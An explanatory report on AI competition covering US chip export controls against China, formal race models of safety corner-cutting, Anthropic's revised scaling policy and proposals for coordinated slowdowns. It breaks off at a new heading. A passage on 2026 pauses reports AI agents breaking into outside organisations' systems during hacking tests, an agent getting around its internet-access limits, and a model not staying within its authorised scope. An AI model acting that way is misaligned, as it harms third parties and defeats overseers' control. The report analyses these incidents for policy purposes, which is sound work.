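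Ord argues that open weights become less valuable as models need more compute for each answer, because the user has to pay for that compute. Stolen weights lose value for the same reason. If a thief wants to run a closed model as widely as its developer does, the chips could cost far more than the training the thief avoided paying for.

Many users need only one copy of a model. Someone who wants a contract checked or a short program written gets the same result from a developer with many chips as from one with few, provided both can respond quickly. Extra attempts don't help on tasks the model already gets right. Fogelson and colleagues also find that a lead in inference spending, like a lead in training compute, brings no lasting advantage in success rates.

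They leave open how much the economic gap grows when one side uses its extra compute to do more tasks instead of using more on each, and they expect the answer to vary widely by field. A company that wants to test 10,000 possible drugs could use every copy of a model it can run, as long as its laboratory can keep up with the results.

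## What can export controls achieve if followers keep catching up?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Sellers need a government licence, which officials can refuse. Even so, by mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only about six months behind the frontier.

Whether a rival's catching up means the controls have failed depends on their aim. A government may want to keep a capability from the rival for good, or only to delay the rival. It may also want to limit how widely the rival can use AI, or to gain time for safety work.

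### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the original controls in October 2023, restricting both the chips China could buy and its ability to make its own. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A January 2025 rule would have required licences worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it but kept the earlier controls on China.

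Policy on less advanced chips changed more often. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the rules. In April 2025 the administration began requiring export licences for the chip, then agreed in July to grant them. Beijing then warned Chinese companies against buying it, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the administration had said it would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China, with a 25% payment to the US government. But in July a Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", AsiaOne's *US official says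 Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

On 19 November 2026 a BIS rule took effect covering chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Business Times. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with some exceptions. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing Chinese companies with computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

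### The case for controls

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and could happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might gain an advantage by concentrating on military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become lasting because AI could help its owners build better AI.

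Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) develops the argument in two scenarios. In one, the US government cracks down on smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, it leaves these routes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap Chinese models in data centres around the world.

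Anthropic says only that a 12-to-24-month lead "may be possible". But it doesn't consider a third scenario, in which the government tightens controls and Chinese developers stay close anyway. The projected lead also depends on stopping distillation, so it isn't an estimate of what chip controls can achieve alone. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and needs chips that suppliers might otherwise sell to China.

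### Permanent denial and delay

Fogelson and colleagues find that export controls can preserve a lead indefinitely only in abilities that have no ceiling. If an ability has a ceiling and the restricted country's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, controls only delay that country from catching up.

In the METR example, a follower with a fixed budget waits seven and a half years to reach 90% success on a one-hour task. Losing access to better algorithms extends that wait to about 32 years. If export controls instead stopped its chips from improving, the same figures imply a wait of about ten years, so chip controls alone might have a modest effect on such a follower.

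Most real followers keep adding compute. If controls take away part of it, the follower reaches each level later by:

delay = ln k / ln G

Here k is how many times more compute the follower would have had without controls, and G is the factor by which its effective compute grows each year. In the table, G is 9, on the assumption that the follower's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year.

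| Share of compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.6 months |
| Half | 3.8 months |
| Two-thirds | 6 months |
| 90% | 12.6 months |

Export controls that slow the growth of a follower's compute cause a delay that keeps increasing, whereas a one-off loss of compute causes a fixed delay. Suppose controls reduce that growth from threefold to twofold a year. The follower would then take about two and a half years to reach a capability level it would otherwise have reached in two, and just over six years to reach one it would have reached in five.

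Similar arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year, an 11-fold shortfall would put China just under 12 months behind. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the lag would be about eight months.

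A 24-month lead would require a 144-fold shortfall even at the slower rate, so chips alone are unlikely to produce the upper end of Anthropic's range. Leaders would also have to keep their methods from spreading, or use their extra chips to find better algorithms much faster than followers can. Anthropic expects this algorithmic advantage to grow as models do more of the research.

### Limits on use and time for safety

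Export controls can still achieve the third aim even if Chinese models match American ones, because running a model widely takes many more chips than running a few copies. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, which shows how a chip shortage can limit use, even if poor planning contributed.

But a government can give its armed forces priority over ordinary customers when chips are scarce. Anthropic fears that China could use AI to automate surveillance and repression of its whole population, which might take a great deal of compute. It also warns that if a new model can find software flaws or coordinate drones, a government could put that ability to use within weeks. These two uses might require far fewer copies of a model than mass surveillance, so a general chip shortage would do less to prevent them.

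The last aim, time for safety work, depends on how long leaders can delay a release without being overtaken. Export controls can give them more time only against Chinese developers. In May 2026 the four leading American developers were within about three and a half months of one another. If one of them paused for a year to improve safety, its American rivals would probably overtake it even if China were two years behind. A longer lead over China therefore helps much more if the American developers slow down together.

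### Objections to controls

One objection to export controls is that a chip shortage pushes Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so efficiency can't replace chips. That is a good reason to expect controls to slow Chinese research, but it is a weaker answer to the objection when Chinese developers can adopt methods others have already found.

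Controls could also help China's chip industry by removing foreign competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warns that they could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, and Anthropic points out that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls. China therefore wanted its own chips anyway, but controls still give its developers more reason to use them.

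Switching to Chinese chips has been difficult. Semafor reports that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on them. For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does, so a protected market can't raise it much. A protected market would help Huawei more if Chinese factories learned to make enough memory. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment may therefore matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips.

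Huang also argues that selling to China preserves American influence. Anthropic expects the opposite, because China could use American chips at home while Huawei supplied data centres in other countries with older chips that China no longer needed. Which effect is larger depends partly on how many chips Huawei can spare, and it currently makes far fewer than Nvidia.

The controls also hurt other countries. After the November rule, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. Holland & Knight says the rule immediately disrupts some Israel-based chip designers, because they cannot qualify for a status that lets factories make and ship their chips without a licence.

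### Enforcement and the November rule

The earlier controls had large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Renting remote access to AI chips could soon matter almost as much as smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

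The government was slow to restrict rented chips. In January 2025, a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. The rule came 22 months later. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Nvidia lobbied against it, and Chinese companies tried to secure overseas capacity before it arrived.

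A court challenge could weaken the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it that authority. The House passed a bill on remote access 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic's paper came out in May.

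The 750-chip limit still allows training runs that were impressive two years ago. DeepSeek could have pretrained V3 on 750 H100s in about five months. The limit is much tighter for a model like Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between connected data centres, because the rule counts them as one.

It is too early to credit the rule with delaying GLM-5.5. Tom's Hardware blames reduced access to chips, but the rule took effect only in the month Z.ai had planned to release the model. According to The Business Times, safeguards against distillation were already contributing to the delay, and the rule could prolong it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation would have an earlier effect because they mainly disrupt post-training. He expected limits on remote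 computing to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs needed for flagship models.

Moonshot has more to lose from the rule because it prefers to rent computing power overseas. It has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is looking for more capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times. But the rule on data centres applies worldwide, so large European operators would need licences too.

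Moonshot expects that losing this access completely would add six months between major releases, doubling the interval. By the formula above, that delay would correspond to losing two-thirds of its compute. If every later interval also doubled, Moonshot would fall another six months behind its old schedule with each release.

The average effect on China would be smaller. If remote access provides a quarter of China's compute, losing all of it would set the country back by less than two months. The actual delay may be longer, because developers seem to rely heavily on rented chips to train their best models.

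### What the record can show

The American lead appears to have shrunk while controls were in force. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more in 2022, but that after Chinese releases in July 2026 it seemed to be only weeks. The 2022 figure was an informal estimate, and most measurements for 2026 give a lag longer than weeks. Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, whose models benefit from the comparison.

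Even if the lead shrank this much, we don't know what would have happened without controls. Chinese developers might have caught up completely by 2024, or they might be no closer than they are now.

The evidence so far mostly shows what Chinese developers can do when controls are incomplete. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* reports that the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, citing the White House, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Neither model shows how well a Chinese developer could do without American chips.

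Chinese executives' complaints are evidence that export controls have some effect. According to Anthropic, one executive told an interviewer that access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. But executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

To tell delay from failure, researchers would need to track Chinese developers' compute as well as their scores:

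| Chinese developers' compute | Their lag behind the frontier | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grows more slowly | Increases | Controls are causing a delay |
| Grows more slowly | Stays the same | Better methods or copying are making up for the lost chips |
| Keeps growing as before | Stays the same | Enforcement has failed, so capabilities have not been put to the test |
| Keeps growing as before | Increases | Something else is responsible, such as safeguards against distillation |

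Researchers should measure the lag in months rather than the gap in points. They would also have to wait for models that developers began training after the rule took full effect, because results from early 2027 will mostly reflect chips that developers already had.

Comparing Chinese developers with one another could also help separate the effect of the November rule from that of safeguards against distillation. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems using its chips. If the rule is effective, Moonshot and Alibaba should lose ground to the other two. If all four slow down by a similar amount, the safeguards are a more likely cause.

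Chan considers models trained entirely on Chinese chips the real benchmark, and Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If such a model were only six months behind the frontier, further limits on finished chips would probably achieve little. If it were two years behind, blocking the remaining ways to get American chips could produce the kind of lead Anthropic describes, at least until Chinese chips improved.

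## Do developers take more risks when their rivals are close behind?

A longer lead over China would make AI safer only if the leading developers used the extra time to be careful. The case for seeking such a lead depends on the assumption that a developer with rivals close behind will skip tests and release models too early. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races and reached different conclusions about when a close rival is dangerous.

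### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is:

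score = x − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, which is the winner's safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − h. Hostility, h, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

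Suppose there are two teams, each knows how skilled the other is, and the better one leads by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − h) × s. The follower therefore doesn't try to overtake if:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − h) × s

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ / h. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without provoking a challenge, so the chance of disaster is:

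risk = 1 − Δ / h

If the lead is larger than h, the leader can be completely safe. With h at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk. The leader wins in both cases, but it is much less careful when its rival is close.

### Knowledge, hostility and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model of the race for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know no team's skill, not even their own. The table uses their formulas to show the risk of disaster with two teams, averaged over all the skill levels the teams might have.

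| Hostility (h) | Range of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A larger μ lowers the risk because it makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. Lower hostility also reduces the risk, unless the risk is already zero.

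The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill. If teams know their own skill, whether also knowing their rival's makes the race safer depends on μ and h. Teams that know only their own skill cut corners when they are weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. If they also know each other's skill, they cut corners whenever they are close in skill, even if both are strong. When μ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in skill than to both be weak, so knowing the rival's skill makes the race more dangerous.

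AI developers are probably closest to the last column, since they publish test scores and can try each other's products. But each can still keep its best model secret.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If h is 1, μ is 2 and all teams know each other's skill, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and μ is large, because only weak teams then cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If teams know only their own skill and h is 0.5, five teams are riskier than two when μ is 2 (44% against 19%) but safer when μ is 5 (1.3% against 3%).

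### Closer rivals, smaller prizes

If diminishing returns bring developers closer together, Δ shrinks and the leader has more reason to take risks. But if the models are nearly alike, coming second may also be less bad, which lowers h. In the formula for two teams that know each other's skill, the risk depends only on the ratio Δ / h, so halving both Δ and h leaves it unchanged.

If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and h stays at 1, the risk rises from 60% to 80%. If h also falls, from 1 to 0.25, the risk drops from 60% to 20%.

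When teams know only their own skill, a smaller prize helps less. In that column of the table, halving h from 1 to 0.5 and μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 33% to 56%, while the risk in the last column stays at 42%.

Which effect is stronger therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth. A company that sells nearly the same product as its rivals may lose little by releasing a model a month after them. A government may still fear a rival's small lead if it expects AI to speed up AI research or thinks a slight lead would decide a war. For that government, h could stay near 1 even as the lead shrinks to weeks. Flattening could then make competition between companies safer and competition between states more dangerous.

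### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their model has two states, and if one has a score d points higher than the other, its chance of winning is:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The constant m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

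More decisive races (those with a higher m) are usually more dangerous. When m is low, cutting corners on safety barely improves a state's chances of winning, so both states are careful even if they are evenly matched. When m is very high, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues for teams that know each other's skill, including the finding that safety falls as the lead shrinks.

Decisiveness also determines whether states should know each other's capabilities. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In an example with h at 0.9, sharing this information makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

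Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race.

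Diminishing returns to pretraining could make AI races more or less decisive. If users barely notice the difference between two models, a small lead attracts few extra users. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers know what more effort will achieve, which might be true of a mature AI industry.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's caution matters. If the loser can cause a disaster too, both states are less careful, because each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. This version fits AI better, since a developer in second place still trains and releases powerful models.

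### A follower that gambles

A larger lead is not always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows over time. Each state can use the technology now or wait to understand it better. It can also use a weaker version than its knowledge allows, which is safer but less likely to win.

In their model, the effect of a close rival depends on how hostile the states are and how well the follower's technology already works. At the lowest levels of hostility, neither state uses the technology until it is safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits. The danger comes when the follower catches up and both states have a good chance of winning, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

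If hostility is high and the follower's technology works fairly well, the result reverses, and catching up makes the race safer. The follower fears losing and has a real chance of winning if it acts at once, so it gambles. A follower that catches up can hold back and still match its earlier performance. In one of the paper's examples, using the most powerful version a state can build causes a disaster 11% of the time, while holding back one level cuts this to 1%.

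Armstrong and colleagues miss this danger because the follower in their model never wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower has a chance to win at every stage, even when it is behind.

Human behaviour also provides some evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people race by choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. People took more risks when they fell behind. But the risk fell on the player who took it, so the result may not apply to disasters that would harm everyone.

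These findings complicate the case for export controls. China might stop competing for a particular capability if it were far behind. But a hostile rival that is several months behind, and whose AI models already work well, could take more risks instead. We can't tell from the models behind these findings how many months would separate the two outcomes.

### More rivals, or a bigger prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of having more competitors from the effect of what they compete for. In this model the labs are level, and each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. More research brings powerful AI sooner but raises the chance of a catastrophe. A lab agrees to one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's total risk by at least:

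hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains. κ measures how much a one-month head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. (Risk here means cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.)

With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. The rest comes from impatience and from each lab counting only its own third of the danger.

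The table gives results for the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, head start twice as decisive | 15 months | 81% |

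The formula multiplies the prize's share by the value of a head start, so halving either has the same effect. By these figures, making a head start half as decisive could roughly cancel out the effect of moving from two labs to three.

The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The direction of the results is more informative than their size, but it also depends on assumptions. The table is based on the assumption that each extra lab reduces the share of the danger that the others count as their own. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, though the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

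If every lab published its research immediately, rivals could catch up instantly and no lab could get ahead. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would then fall to about 6%. In practice, followers take months to catch up, so labs still have a reason to race. With κ at 0.075, a five-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 45%.

### Anthropic ties delay to its lead

In 2024 Anthropic restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that commitment with ones that depend on its competitors.

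Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor near that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

The promise about a lead closely matches the race models in which a leader is more careful the further ahead it is. That promise would rarely have applied in May 2026, when the leading American developers were close together. The promise to match careful competitors can apply without a lead, but only if all of them are careful.

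People disagree about how much the policy changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who helped make the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. A commenter replied that the old text read as unconditional and called the change "massive".

Anthropic's stated reason for the new policy is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new policy shows that competition influenced what Anthropic was willing to promise, but not that Anthropic became less careful in practice.

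### Pauses with rivals close behind

Several developers slowed down later in 2026 even though they had no large lead. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

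In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Meta also delayed a model, and that its chief executive cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

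These cases rule out the simplest prediction, that a developer with close rivals never slows down. They are weaker evidence against the race models, which predict less caution in a close race but not necessarily none. The pauses with a known length also set developers back only slightly. If progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 15 points a year, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls behind by about 0.6 points, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. OpenAI probably lost even less ground to Anthropic, which paused some work during the same summer.

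The developers also had selfish reasons to stop. In the race models, a disaster hurts every competitor equally, but a company whose agents break into someone else's systems faces most of the lawsuits, investigations and lost customers itself. An AI model that ignores the limits its users set is also a worse product. A developer might therefore pause after an incident like this no matter how close its rivals were, but still take too little care over dangers that would mainly harm other people.

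The public record is also one-sided, because developers announce some of their pauses but have little reason to announce that they skipped or shortened a test. The incidents might be signs of haste, but a developer with no competitors could have made the same mistakes.

To learn whether close rivals make developers less careful, researchers would need to compare how long the same developer tests its models when its lead is large and when it is small. Anthropic's gains in autumn 2026 could allow this comparison if the company publishes how long it held its models back and why. Such delays can be short. OpenAI shelved a release, but Epoch AI was already testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

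## Can a crowded field of developers agree to slow down?

A developer that pauses alone loses ground to every rival that keeps working, but none would lose its place if they all slowed down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among American AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but adds that no single developer can risk going first.

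### Why the number of developers matters

Every capable developer is another party that has to agree. If each had a 90% chance of accepting the same terms and decided independently, four developers would all accept 66% of the time and ten only 35%. In practice they influence one another. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

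A developer also gains more by staying out of an agreement to slow down when the field is larger. Suppose N equal developers share a market, and all but one slow down. If the holdout wins every customer, its share rises from 1/N to the whole market, so its sales double if there were two developers and grow tenfold if there were ten. This is an upper limit, because a small lead rarely wins every customer.

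Checking that everyone complies also gets harder. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued that developers would need to confirm that rivals had slowed and that nobody was secretly using the agreement to get ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty that restricted nuclear tests avoided a similar problem by leaving out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors inside every company.

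Some rules would have to become stricter as the number of developers grows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. One company at that limit would create a risk of about 11% a year, and four would create a combined risk of about 38% a year if their risks were independent.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, describes a scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. If each developer had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a group of three would face a 14% chance of a pause and a group of ten a 40% chance. The auditor would catch dangerous models more often in the larger group, but each developer would have less reason to join it.

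Open-weight models add a further difficulty. A developer that joins an agreement can stop training its next model, but it can't withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. Anyone with enough chips can keep improving those weights, including people who never took part in the negotiations.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the members of an agreement are L months ahead of the nearest developer outside it. They slow to a fraction p of their earlier speed, while the outsider keeps advancing at the frontier's old speed. The outsider catches up after:

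T = L / (1 − p)

By then the members have delayed their own progress by (1 − p) × T, which equals L. With a six-month lead, they could stop for six months, work at half speed for a year, or work at three-quarters speed for two years. In each case they gain six months for safety work before the outsider catches up.

The relevant lead is over the nearest developer outside the agreement. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for May 2026 and a frontier speed of 15 points a year.

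| Who stops | Nearest developer outside | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 2.2 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Meta | 3.4 |
| All four | Moonshot | 6.2 |

Persuading Google DeepMind and Anthropic to join OpenAI in slowing down adds little more than a month. Persuading Meta as well nearly doubles the time available, so even the fourth-best American developer could greatly weaken the agreement by staying out. The scores are too uncertain to give an exact number of months, and the developers' ranking has changed since May.

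### Amodei's case for a longer lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He believes AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also fears that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

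By pacing he means giving developers enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. He does not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with compliance checks.

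The second step may be illegal without government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver and notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

The New Indian Express reports that, for the third step, he proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody has a way to measure self-improvement from outside.

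Amodei accepts that the limit in the formula above applies until China agrees. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He concludes that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But in November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A lead of that size can't provide two extra years unless Chinese developers also slow down.

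### Qian's reply

When people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead and then slow down, she asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better. In her December reply to Amodei, she warns that "get ahead first" could therefore permanently block regulation of the pace of AI development.

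She argues that better measurements won't solve this, because many of the fears have little to do with the frontier. Tests show Chinese models months behind, so people point to China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but extra power can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. People also cite researchers who have moved back to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Bauschard (2026) had made a similar objection in *The Race to What?* in September, asking which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long.

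Qian's warning is compatible with the formula, but it shows a gap in how people use it. A six-month lead allows a three-month delay now, with three months left over. To tell whether a lead is large enough, a government must decide how much time it needs and how much lead it wants to keep. "Get ahead first" follows only if the current lead is smaller than those two amounts combined.

The United States can widen its lead without speeding up frontier development by blocking a rival's access to chips or to American models' outputs. Qian notes that it could also widen the lead by advancing faster, including through recursive self-improvement. That would increase the danger that the slowdown is supposed to reduce.

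Amodei has not waited for a larger lead before acting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would slow American developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now considers the American advantage large enough for reasonable precautions, and that he still supports three bills on chips. President Trump better illustrates Qian's problem. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins".

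### A lead in chips instead of months

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei should focus on the US lead over China in compute rather than in research. The United States is only a few months ahead in research, and China could erase that lead by stealing model weights or copying methods. But the United States has about nine times as much compute. If China used half its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and have 17 times as much as China left for running models.

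Parrack also estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could cut its speed by nearly half without losing ground. No such advantage has shown up yet. Chinese developers stayed roughly half a year behind in early 2026, so they were advancing about as fast as the leaders, perhaps partly by copying them.

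A crowded American field weakens this argument, because China as a whole had slightly more compute than OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If Beijing combined that compute in one project and American companies kept theirs separate, no American developer would have a large advantage over it. Parrack lists this among the objections to his case.

### Would followers slow down too?

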